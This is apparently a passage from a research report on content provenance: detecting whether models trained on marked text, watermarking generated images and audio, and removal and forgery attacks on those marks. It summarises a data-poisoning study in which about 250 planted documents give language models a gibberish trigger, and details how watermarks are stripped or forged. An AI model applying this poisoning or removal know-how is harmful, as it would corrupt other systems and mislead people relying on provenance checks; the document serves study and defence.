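t = 0.01 / (0.1 / √1,000) ≈ 3.2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008. With 20 documents, t is only about 0.45, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

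Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model on text that included four sets of test questions. Each set appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens, yet the method detected all four. These conditions are much more realistic than repeating a text 1,000 times. But a set of test questions has hundreds or thousands of entries, so the result applies better to a long-running blog or a publisher's archive than to a single essay. A writer who uses the method also has to let a model rewrite her prose, which may be acceptable for test questions but not for a poem.

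### Training on watermarked text

Watermarks in generated text can also survive training, and detecting them does not require private versions for comparison. Such a watermark uses a secret key to favour certain words after certain other words. A model trained on enough of this text learns some of the same patterns.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes an early test of whether a watermark in text survives training. The researchers used Llama-2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned another model on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text carried the watermark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which first reported the work, gives p-values below 10⁻⁵ with as little as 5% of the training text marked.

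Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) obtained a much stronger result in *TextSeal*. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,352 that passed their quality checks. At each point in each solution, they gave the smaller model the preceding text and recorded the token it predicted as most likely to come next. They then used the secret key to score each prediction. The scores should be random for a model that never saw the watermark.

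Repeated phrases can bias this test, because the model may copy a phrase's continuation from earlier in the same solution. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each phrase only once per solution, and each pair of phrase and prediction only once overall. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴. It fell to about 10⁻¹¹⁰ when they gave more weight to places where several words were plausible, because the watermark has more influence there.

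These p-values are so small mostly because the test used so much text. It covered between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions, so a p-value of 10⁻⁸⁴ corresponds to an average shift of only about 1.5% of a standard deviation per prediction. If a model learned an author's watermark as well as the model in the experiment did, a book of 130,000 tokens would give a result about five standard deviations from chance, which is strong evidence, but a post of 2,000 tokens would give a result less than one standard deviation from chance, which is no evidence. Even the estimate for the book is optimistic, because the model in the experiment was fine-tuned only on watermarked solutions, whereas the author's book would be a tiny part of a large training set.

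Sander and colleagues' test is mainly meant to help a company find out whether a competitor has trained on its models' outputs. An author could also use it if she had a watermarking model rephrase her work. But she would need the watermark's secret key, and if she used a commercial assistant, the assistant's provider would hold that key.

### Deduplication, paraphrasing and closed models

Developers usually remove duplicates from their training data, partly to save computing time. This seriously threatens copyright traps, because removing exact copies reduces 1,000 repetitions to one. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore varied the copies slightly. When they replaced four of the 100 tokens in each copy, the AUC for a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Software that looks for near-duplicates could still catch these copies,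 but it would have to search much more aggressively and might also discard useful text.

STAMP and watermarked rephrasings don't rely on repetition, but deduplication can still remove the marked text if the author's original wording is already online, because the developer may keep the old copy and discard the marked one. Pictures have the same problem. *RECOVER*, a method for detecting misuse of unmarked pictures, argues that marks cannot protect anything its owner has already released.

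Paraphrasing threatens all three text methods. If a developer has a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, the facts and arguments remain, but most of the word choices change and a meaningless trap may disappear altogether. This can happen even if the developer only wants to clean up badly written pages. However, rewriting every page takes computing time, and a copier who wants to imitate the illustrator's writing style has a reason to keep her exact words.

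Access to the model is often the main obstacle. The tests for traps and STAMP need the probabilities that the model gives to every token of a text the author chooses. The *TextSeal* test needs the model's most likely next token at every position. Anyone can get these from a model whose weights are public, but a company that offers only a chat window may provide neither. The author would then need the company's cooperation or a court order. The tests for marks in pictures and voices are less restricted, because SIREN and VoiceMark need only the pictures or speech that the model generates.

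### What a positive test can prove

If a model never trained on the illustrator's blog, her trap would still beat all 999 alternatives in about 1 of every 1,000 tests. That does not make it 99.9% likely that a model giving this result trained on her blog. If she tests 50 models that never trained on it, the chance that at least one gives this result is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. She should therefore say how many models she tested, or use several traps. Two independent traps would both come first by chance in about one in a million tests of a single such model. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), a survey, gives p-values below 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as examples of strong evidence that a model trained on watermarked text.

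A company could also accuse her of using the model to rank 1,000 sentences and then claiming that the top-ranked one was the published trap. She can rule this out by depositing all the sentences and a record of the random choice with a third party before publication. The deposit also shows that she did not write the alternatives later to make them harder to predict.

Even a very strong result from an honest test shows only that the model trained on a copy of the marked text. It does not show who copied the text or from where, since another site may have reposted her blog. It also does not show that the training was illegal, which depends on the law and on any licence she gave. The result can still be useful, for example if a company denies using her work at all or if her licence excludes commercial training. A negative result is weak evidence that the model did not train on her work, especially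 with traps, which fail to detect most of the models trained on them.

### Deliberately spoiling text

An author might prefer to make her text harmful to train on, as Nightshade does for pictures. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text this takes. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on far more ordinary text than the smallest.

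One person can easily publish 250 documents, so a single author could affect a large model if the developer collected them and did not filter them out. But the models in the experiment produced gibberish only when given the trigger phrase, and nothing in the result suggests that they learned less from the rest of their data. The illustrator could not use this method to stop a model from imitating her writing, and the gibberish would affect anyone who happened to use the phrase.

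As with Nightshade, she would probably have more influence over rare subjects, such as her name or a technique she invented, because few web pages may mention them. If she published false statements about these subjects, they could mislead a model, but they would also mislead her readers. If she hid the statements from readers in the page's code, a developer who extracts only the visible text would discard them, along with any copyright traps hidden the same way.

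## How generated images, audio and video are marked

An illustrator can use a tracing mark as evidence only if the mark survives when someone else trains a model on the illustrator's work. The operator of a generator has an easier task because it handles every output before anyone else does. It can add a signal to the finished file, put a pattern in the noise a diffusion model starts from, or attach a signed record. It can also leave the file unchanged and keep a searchable log of its model's outputs.

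### Training an encoder and a decoder together

Google trains SynthID-Image's two networks together: an encoder f, which adds the mark to a finished picture x, and a decoder g, which looks for it. Gowal and colleagues write the aim of training as

minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop or JPEG compression, and ℓ is the penalty when the decoder gives the wrong answer (+1 for marked, −1 for unmarked). d estimates how visible the mark is, and ε is the upper limit on d. The training software edits marked and unmarked pictures, checks the decoder's answers and adjusts both networks. The encoder learns to make marks that survive the edits, and the decoder learns to detect those marks.

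The mark can also carry a message, such as which company's generator made the picture. A longer message or a sturdier mark requires a more visible change to the picture. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't improve the marks in pictures that people have already shared, so the decoder has to keep detecting old versions of the mark.

Marking finished pictures lets Google use one detector for all its generators, present and future. But anyone who downloads an open model can skip a separate marking step. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, therefore built the mark into the model. They fine-tuned the part of a latent diffusion model that turns the compressed picture into pixels, so that every picture the model generates contains the mark. This took about a minute on one graphics processor.

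*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a similar pair of networks for speech. The first network produces a very quiet sound that the software adds to the recording. Training penalizes this network if the sound is too loud in any frequency band at any moment, so the speech masks it, much as it masks a voice cloak. Training also replaces random stretches of the marked recording with silence, other speech or the unmarked original. The second network, the detector, therefore learns to classify each of the 16,000 values in a second of sound separately, and can pick out a single cloned sentence in a genuine interview.

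The researchers tested AudioSeal on 10,000 ten-second clips. It worked almost perfectly after MP3 compression or a 25% increase in speed. After they added white noise, it caught 86% of marked clips and wrongly flagged 4% of unmarked ones. After a filter removed low frequencies, it caught 82% of marked clips but also flagged 60% of unmarked ones, which made it nearly useless. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best detection threshold for each type of edit. A platform doesn't know how a file has been edited, so it has to use one threshold for everything.

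### How many bits have to match

Stable Signature's message has 48 bits. To check a picture, the operator extracts 48 bits and counts how many match its own message. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss. The probability that at least 41 match is

[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. That is about 3.1 in 10 million. With a threshold of 40, the probability would rise to about 1.7 in a million, so an operator who wants fewer than one false match per million pictures needs at least 41 matching bits.

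If the operator gives each of 1,000 users a different message, an unmarked picture has 1,000 chances to match one of them. The threshold then has to rise to 44 to keep the overall risk of a false match below one in a million. A mark can therefore withstand less damage when it is used to identify the user than when it is used to identify the generator.

A threshold of 41 tolerates seven wrong bits. If an edit flips each bit independently with a probability of 10%, about 90% of marked pictures still pass. At 20%, only about 23% do, so slightly heavier editing can make most marks undetectable. With a stricter threshold, set for one false match in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area. They detected 65% after a milder crop combined with a brightness change and compression.

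The coin-toss calculation can be misleading, because a network's output bits for unmarked pictures may favour certain values or vary together. Fernandez and colleagues found both problems in their extractor and had to correct for them. Gowal and colleagues avoid the assumption by comparing a picture's detection score with the scores of n real unmarked pictures:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

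With 999 unmarked pictures, p cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, so an operator who wants to limit false matches to one in a million needs about a million unmarked pictures.

### SynthID-Image's own tests

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday edits, including crops, rotations, filters, text overlays and compression. They chose the strength of each edit at random in one set of tests and used the most severe setting they considered reasonable in another. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the severe edits. The table compares SynthID-O with Meta's WAM, the watermark that came second overall.

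| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All, most severe strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Crops, rotations and similar, most severe strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined, most severe strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O also did best when people looked for visible flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, so its detection rate did not come from a more visible mark. Reading the message was less reliable than detecting the mark. Under the most severe edits, the decoder read 98.07% of the message's 136 bits correctly, an average of 2.6 wrong bits per picture. An operator would need to build some repetition into the message to identify a customer reliably.

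Even the "most severe" edits are ordinary ones, so these detection rates do not measure how well SynthID-O resists the attackers Gowal and colleagues discuss, who try to remove or forge the mark. Google also chose the edits, which may favour its own system over competitors trained on different ones. All the test pictures were photographs, which the researchers considered the most likely source of misinformation, so the results don't show how well the mark would survive in an illustrator's line drawing. The researchers list sparse drawings and pictures with large areas of uniform colour among the hardest to mark.

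### Patterns in the starting noise

An operator can mark a picture by controlling the noise a diffusion model starts from, instead of altering the finished picture. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*. Their software draws random noise and computes its Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. It replaces the values in a set of rings with secret ones. The rings surround the centre of the transform, where the broadest waves are. The software then reverses the transform, and the model generates a picture as usual. The mark affects what the model draws, such as the layout of the scene, but viewers have no unmarked original to compare the picture with.

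To check a picture, the operator runs the denoising steps backwards. At each step, the software uses the model's noise prediction to move to a slightly noisier state. The predictions change little between neighbouring steps, so the result is close to the original starting noise, even if the operator doesn't know the user's prompt. The software then computes

η = (1/σ²) Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²

where kᵢ are the secret values, yᵢ are the values found in the same places in the recovered noise, and σ² measures how much the recovered values vary. If η is much smaller than random noise would produce, the picture carries the mark. The distribution of η for random noise is known, so the operator can calculate a p-value.

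Wen and colleagues chose rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves a ring unchanged. They reported an AUC of 0.935 for rotated pictures. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) rebuilt the system and matched the original results for unedited pictures and came close for blurred ones, but its AUC for rotated pictures was only 0.463, no better than guessing. Other model versions and settings did not help. There may have been a mistake in the reproduction, but the result suggests the method depends heavily on recovering the starting noise accurately.

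Tree-Ring also supports only a few distinguishable keys, according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), so it is poorly suited to identifying individual users. Because every picture starts from noise with the same pattern, the generator's pictures also become less varied. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) introduces the PRC watermark, which is designed to solve both problems. PRC stands for pseudorandom code, whose encoded messages look random to anyone without the key.

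The starting noise is a list of numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The PRC watermark keeps the sizes of these numbers random but takes their signs from the code:

zᵢ = cᵢ · |yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is an ordinary random number, cᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the code, and zᵢ is the number the generator uses. The code changes for every picture. The key is a list of small groups of positions, chosen so that the signs in each group almost always multiply to +1. Without the list, the signs look random. To look for the mark, the operator recovers the starting noise and checks how many groups still multiply to +1. In an unmarked picture, about half do.

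This lets the detector tolerate many errors. If an edit flips each sign with probability p, and each group has three positions, the average product falls from about 1 to (1 − 2p)³. That is 0.51 if 10% of the signs flip, and 0.064 if 30% do. The detector can still measure even the smaller value by averaging over thousands of groups. If half the signs flip, the average is zero, and adding more groups doesn't help.

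Gunn and colleagues could reliably store 512 bits in a picture, enough for a user's identity and the time. In theory, no practical test can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key, so the mark should not reduce quality. But the researchers say their working version doesn't fully meet the conditions of the proof, and they warn against using it where hiding the mark is critical.

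Ordinary cropping can defeat this design. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half the signs and consistently made the message unreadable, probably because the code ties each sign to a position and the crop moves everything. They also proved that no code of this kind can work reliably once an edit changes more than half its signs. However, the proof concerns signs that change independently, whereas a crop moves them together, so a detector might recover some of the signs by trying different positions and sizes.

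Each detection attempt would take a lot of computation, because the detector has to run the diffusion model backwards. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check far more files than generators produce, so slow detection is a serious drawback. *Reject and Report* (2026) notes that a mark that exists only in the starting noise can also be transferred to an unrelated picture.

### Signed records, including from cameras

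Watermark detection is probabilistic, whereas a digital signature is either valid or invalid. Under the C2PA standard, developed by the coalition of the same name, the generator notes how it made the file, including whether it used AI. It also computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts both in a record, signs the record with a private key and usually embeds it in the file. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

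If someone edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software can add a new signed record that includes the old one. Other software may leave a record that no longer matches the picture, or no record at all. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format as ways a record can get lost or stop working. The picture then looks like any other unsigned file. C2PA therefore allows a watermark in the picture to point to a copy of the record stored online. This helps only if the watermark survives and the viewer's software looks for it.

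A camera can sign a photograph as soon as someone takes it. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phones do this. The phone creates the private key inside a security chip, from which it is very hard to extract. It uses a new key and certificate for every photograph, so nobody can use them to link a person's anonymous photographs to those posted under their name. An internal clock, separate from the one the user can change, lets the phone sign the time even offline. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the signed record also distinguishes ordinary camera photographs from those the user has edited with AI.

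Camera makers have mainly offered such tools to newsrooms. Sony (2025) introduced signed video for news organisations on five cameras, and Canon (2026) followed with a system for photographs from two camera models. A camera's signature does not prove that a scene was real, because someone could photograph a generated picture on a screen. The illustrator could use a signing camera for portraits and drawings on paper, but for digital drawings she would need drawing software that signs its files.

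### Searching a log of outputs

The operator can also log an embedding of every picture it generates. When a client submits a suspicious picture, the operator computes its embedding and looks for a close match in the log. Gowal and colleagues describe this as a complement to watermarking. It can work even if a screenshot removes the metadata or damages the watermark, as long as the picture still looks similar enough to have a close embedding. Heavy cropping or redrawing can change the embedding too much to find a match.

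False matches become more common as the log grows. If an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any one entry, it has about a 1% chance of matching at least one in a log of ten billion pictures, and about a 10% chance in a log of 100 billion. The operator can require a closer match, but will then miss more edited copies. It can also delete old entries, which saves money but makes older fakes impossible to find.

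Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring both a watermark and a match in the log. This would make forgery harder, but it would also miss every picture that fails either check. A company that wants to find as many of its own outputs as possible should accept either one, although this would produce more false matches. Only the operator can offer a log search, because nobody else has a record of everything its users generated.

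### Marks and public detectors in 2026

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to generated images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to supported audio in July, and announced marking for text in the EU in October. OpenAI uses both C2PA and SynthID because a C2PA record can hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Its public checker looks for each separately, so a client can still get a positive result if only one remains.

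In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple is due to join them (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users can upload images, video and audio, and the detector shows which segments of a video or audio file carry a mark. Google bans automated bulk checks on the site, so the detector is more useful to the illustrator's client than to a platform checking millions of uploads.

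Rijo reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. A shared detector makes these marks much more useful, because the client no longer has to guess which of the four companies' generators made an image. But a positive result can also mean that someone used AI to edit a genuine picture. The detector may flag a scan of the illustrator's own drawing if she retouches it with one of these companies' AI tools.

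Google says the detector very rarely flags a file that never carried a mark, but publishes no error rates. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's services. If half of those files were unmarked and the false positive rate were 0.1%, as in the tests of SynthID-O, the detector would wrongly flag 500 files a day.

### Why a negative result does not show that a person made the file

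A file with no detectable mark may come from an open model or from a company that uses another system. It may also predate the company's use of watermarks, or editing may have damaged the mark. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, adds that some of the company's own outputs carry no supported signal. It says not to treat a negative result as proof that a person made the file.

How much a negative result tells the client depends mainly on how many AI-generated files carry a mark. Suppose that half of the suspicious pictures she receives come from AI, and that 40% of those come from generators whose marks the detector recognises. With SynthID-O's detection rate of 99.72% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the probability that a picture with a negative result came from AI is

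0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9972) / [0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9972) + 0.5 × 0.999] ≈ 38%

With WAM's detection rate of 83.37%, the probability would be 40%, so the better detector makes almost no difference. If 90% of the AI-generated pictures came from generators with recognised marks, the probability would fall to about 9% with SynthID-O.

Someone who wants to deceive the illustrator's client can choose a generator that adds no mark, so a negative result is even weaker evidence against a deliberate fake than against AI generation in general. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that when only AI-generated pictures carry labels, people wrongly assume that unlabelled ones are real. This is why Pixel phones also sign ordinary photographs. The client may likewise learn more by asking the illustrator for a signed original than by running a suspicious picture through a detector.

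## Removing and forging marks on generated images and audio

Compression and cropping damage a watermark by accident, but someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as the illustrator's work can choose how to damage the mark and try several methods. His options depend on whether he has a single marked file, a collection of files with the same mark, or a detector he can query repeatedly.

### Disturbing every place where a mark could be

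An attacker with one marked picture usually doesn't know which watermark it carries. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) argues that he doesn't need to, because any sturdy watermark has to change the strengths of the waves in the picture's Fourier transform. A detector has to examine the same limited set of properties in every picture. Individual pixel values are a poor choice because they differ greatly between pictures and cropping removes some of them. Wave strengths are more suitable because realistic pictures all have strong broad waves and weak fine ones, so a watermark can shift these strengths slightly in any picture without looking out of place.

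Their attack looks for a new picture x′ that solves

maximise S(x_w, x′), subject to D(x_w, x′) ≤ t

where x_w is the marked picture, S is the difference between the two pictures' waves, D estimates the visible difference, and t limits it. The search resembles the one for a cloak, but it needs no surrogate model and no detector. Marks that leave the content alone, such as Stable Signature, sit mainly in the fine detail, which the software can disturb pixel by pixel. Tree-Ring changes broader features. So does StegaStamp, an older watermark that slightly alters textures. To disturb these marks, the software learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel, which changes whole regions a little at a time. It also crops the picture slightly.

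*UnMarker* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives results for seven watermarks, with 100 pictures for each. The table compares the attack with diffusion regeneration followed by the same kind of crop. The second number in each cell is LPIPS, the estimate of visible difference, and the researchers treat differences above 0.15 as visible.

| Watermark | Still detected after UnMarker | Still detected after regeneration |
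|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 4% / 0.05 | 0% / 0.31 |
| Tree-Ring | 40% / 0.10 | 79% / 0.31 |
| StegaStamp | 43% / 0.08 | 95% / 0.33 |

Kassis and Hengartner call the marks useless after the attack because the best detection rate was only 43%. But a detection rate below 50% can still be better than guessing. The StegaStamp detector is set to flag at most about 1% of unmarked pictures, so it is still at least 43 times as likely to flag an attacked picture as an unmarked one. If half the pictures a client checks are attacked and half are unmarked, about 98% of those flagged carry the mark. The attack mainly makes a negative result less informative.

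Much of UnMarker's success against Tree-Ring depends on cropping. Without it, the detector still caught 98% of the pictures. Pleimling and colleagues found the same dependence when they compared UnMarker with their own attack, which uses general image models. With cropping, UnMarker left 18% of Tree-Ring marks detectable, while their best model left 56%. They suggest that Tree-Ring's pattern is partly tied to particular positions in the picture.

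The seven watermarks did not include SynthID. Kassis told The Register that the attack cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to around 21%, according to United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports only a success rate of more than 50% on models including Google's, and gives no sample size. These figures are good reason to think SynthID marks can be removed, but they are weaker evidence than the published tests on open watermarks.

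Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible, and that their main goal for the mark is to make attacks without inside access too expensive to run at scale. UnMarker takes about five minutes per picture on a professional graphics processor, so cleaning a million pictures would take more than 83,000 hours of processor time. That is an obstacle to a large disinformation campaign, but a forger selling one drawing would need only about five minutes.

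### Redrawing the scene from a slightly different viewpoint

A newer and much faster attack, described in *RAVEN* (Shamshad, Lukas and Nandakumar, 2026), uses a diffusion model to redraw a picture as if the camera had moved slightly. People see the same scene with the same textures, but after the redrawing and the shift, a hidden mark no longer lines up with the pattern the detector checks for. This takes about six seconds per picture, so a million pictures would take about 1,700 hours.

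The researchers generated pictures from 1,001 prompts and tested 14 watermarks. For six that influence the picture's content, including Tree-Ring, they report detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. For the other eight, they report the share of message bits the detector still read correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Average detection rate, six watermarks | Average bits correct, eight watermarks |
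|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | 86.9% | 71.5% |
| UnMarker | 8.1% | 55.9% |
| RAVEN | 2.9% | 53.1% |

The Tree-Ring results show how much such figures depend on the test set-up. UnMarker left 40% of Tree-Ring marks detectable in its developers' test, 18% in Pleimling and colleagues' test, and 3.1% in Shamshad and colleagues' test. But JPEG compression alone cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 43.4% in that last test, so Shamshad and colleagues seem to have used an unusually fragile version. RingID, a more robust successor to Tree-Ring, is a better measure of their attack. Its detection rate stayed at 100% after both compression and ordinary regeneration, then fell to 26.5% after UnMarker and 2.2% after RAVEN. Shamshad and colleagues suggest training future watermarks on pictures redrawn from other viewpoints, much as developers already train them on cropped pictures.

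Removing a watermark can leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* reports that forensic detectors caught over 98% of pictures processed by six removal methods, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of clean pictures. The traces left by UnMarker survived common later edits. Such detectors could help the illustrator's client, who has one suspicious picture and other reasons to doubt it, but they would help a platform much less. If 1,000 of a million uploads had gone through a removal method, the platform would correctly flag about 980 pictures and wrongly flag up to 9,990. The traces also don't identify the generator, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid leaving traces.

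### Writing a second mark over the first

A program that adds watermarks can also destroy them. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) observe that adding and removing a mark are nearly the same task, since both require a small, hard-to-see change that alters a detector's decision. Adding a second mark of the same type tends to change the features that hold the first. The attacker needs only the marked image and publicly available watermarking software.

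The researchers tested six watermarks as attacks on eight original watermarks, using two collections of pictures, for a total of 96 combinations. When a generator's operator had marked the finished picture, applying the same watermark again with a different message usually did the most damage to the original mark. To choose the second mark automatically, they trained a classifier to recognise which watermark a picture already carried. The table shows how well some of the original marks survived, with detection again set to a false positive rate of 1%.

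| Original watermark | Still detected | Message bits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% | 53.5% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| StegaStamp | 22.2% | 59.2% |
| WAM | 86.2% | 70.7% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% | 74.9% |

The last two rows don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the attack reliably suppresses the original signal. Detectors still recognised most pictures marked with WAM and nearly all of those marked with RoSteALS, so an operator could still tell that its watermark was present. But the attack garbled the messages in the watermarks, so the operator might not be able to identify the user who generated the picture. Ordinary regeneration was more effective than this attack against WAM.

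When someone adds a second watermark to an image that already has one, detectors can usually read the new message. They read 99% of its bits correctly when the two watermarks were of different types. When the same type was used twice, they read 83% correctly for RoSteALS and 78% for WAM. Someone can therefore replace a generator's mark with their own and claim to have made the picture.

Two later tests support the main finding. *FiLM-CAM* (2026) applied a second mark to 1,000 pictures for each of four watermarks, including its own. The detector could then read only 50% to 54% of the original bits, down from 99%. *WARP* (2026) also found that most watermarks do not survive a second application of the same method. When the two methods differed, the stronger mark often erased the weaker one, even when both were about equally visible.

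A company that offers watermarking as a service can refuse to mark a picture that already carries a mark, as *WaterVIB* (2026) proposes. This does not help once people can download the watermarking software and run it without the check. An attacker would also learn from the refusal that his earlier attempt to remove the mark had failed.

Bulychev and colleagues' classifier identified the right watermark 95.3% of the time on pictures like those it was trained on, and 87.8% of the time on a new collection. It did worse on unmarked pictures, mistaking about a third of those in the new collection for marked ones. An attacker can tolerate that error, since it only leads him to process a picture unnecessarily. Recognising the watermark lets him choose an attack designed for it. The researchers cite the NeurIPS 2024 contest "Erasing the Invisible", in which attackers who knew the watermarking method,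 but not its secret key, removed marks more effectively than those who did not know the method. Keeping the method secret therefore offers some protection, but a classifier can weaken that protection if an attacker can collect enough labelled examples.

### Averaging many marked pictures

An attacker with many pictures from the same generator can look for what they have in common. Suppose a watermark adds the same pattern to every picture, with a strength of 4/255, or about 0.016, and that each pixel's value varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a single picture, this variation is 16 times as strong as the mark. Averaging 5,000 pictures shrinks it to

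0.25 / √5,000 ≈ 0.0035

but leaves the mark at 0.016, so the pattern stands out. Subtracting the average of many unmarked pictures removes features that pictures tend to share anyway, such as brighter tops where there is sky.

In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (2024), Yang, Ci and colleagues tested an averaging attack on 12 image watermarks. They subtracted the estimated watermark pattern from 100 marked pictures per test. The attack badly weakened five of the watermarks, including Tree-Ring, whose detector then caught only 14% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. It worked even when the unmarked pictures used for comparison were unrelated to the marked ones. Watermarks that adapt the pattern to each picture, such as Stable Signature, kept an accuracy above 95%.

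Tree-Ring's failure is surprising because its mark is supposed to shape the content of the picture. The averaged pictures showed faint ripples whose Fourier transform closely matched the secret rings, so part of the pattern in the starting noise had evidently passed directly into the finished pictures.

The same ripples made forgery easy. When the researchers added them to unmarked pictures, Tree-Ring's detector classified them all as marked. If the researchers averaged at least 500 pictures first, the forged marks' scores were so close to those of real marks that no threshold could separate the two.

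An operator can make averaging harder by using several patterns. When the pictures in the attacker's collection were marked with three different Tree-Ring keys, the AUC after removal rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. Yang and colleagues consider this a partial remedy and recommend making the pattern depend on the picture. Google took that approach with SynthID. Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder so that a mark extracted from one picture is unlikely to work on another, and they recommend enough randomness that similar pictures get different marks. Very simple pictures remain vulnerable because an attacker can predict what they would look like without the mark. An operator can leave them unmarked, but then can't recognise them later.

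### The dispute over SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's watermarking system, and shown how to strip its marks from generated pictures and insert them into other works. Google denied this. Weatherbed (2026) answered "Kind of, but not really" to the question in the article's title, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*

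The UnMarker figures support the developer's claim that people can remove SynthID marks from many pictures, but not his claim that he worked out how SynthID operates, because UnMarker works without that knowledge. Google could therefore be right that nobody has reverse-engineered the system, even though its marks are removable.

The claim about inserting marks is more serious, but there is much less independent evidence on it. Yang and colleagues could forge Tree-Ring marks by averaging pictures because the same pattern appeared in every one. SynthID's training is meant to prevent that repetition, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could copy a SynthID mark onto an arbitrary photograph. However, this reason is based on Google's design rather than the result of a forgery test.

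Google's public detector now lets outside researchers test forgery directly. They could submit photographs before and after someone adds a supposed SynthID mark and report how many of each the detector flags. A few convincing examples would show that forgery is possible, but measuring how often it works would require a larger sample of ordinary photographs, including some the developer did not choose.

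### Removing marks from audio

Averaging also works on some recordings. Yang and colleagues tested it on two-second clips of Chinese speech marked with AudioSeal, and detection accuracy fell from 100% to about 75%. It fell about as far when they used unrelated unmarked recordings to find the pattern. AudioSeal fits its mark to each recording, but part of the mark evidently repeats across recordings. When the researchers compared the clips with exact unmarked copies, the repeated pattern they found was more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech, so subtracting it would have barely changed what people heard.

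The attack failed on WavMark, another audio watermark. Subtracting the average pattern raised the share of message bits the detector read correctly from less than 80% to 100%, which the researchers could not fully explain. However, the average showed that WavMark's pattern was concentrated in the first second of the clip, which could help an attacker decide which part of a recording to alter.

Re-synthesis by a neural codec is a greater threat to audio marks than MP3 compression, which AudioSeal survived almost perfectly. An MP3 file follows the original waveform fairly closely, whereas a neural codec generates a new waveform from a compact description of the speech, much as an image model regenerates a picture. If that description covers only the words and the voice, the new waveform will not contain the mark.

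This would explain why marks added to finished recordings did so badly against the neural call software described in *CRAW*. An operator can prepare for codecs it knows about, as VoiceMark's developers did, but an attacker can use one released later. These findings concern speech and are not a reliable guide to how well a mark in a generated song would survive.

### Why forgery is a separate danger

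Removing a mark makes a file look like any other unmarked file, and a careful client already knows that a missing mark proves little. Forgery undermines positive results, which people have most reason to trust. For example, a politician could add a generator's mark to genuine footage of himself taking a bribe, then invite reporters to check for the mark as evidence that the footage is fake.

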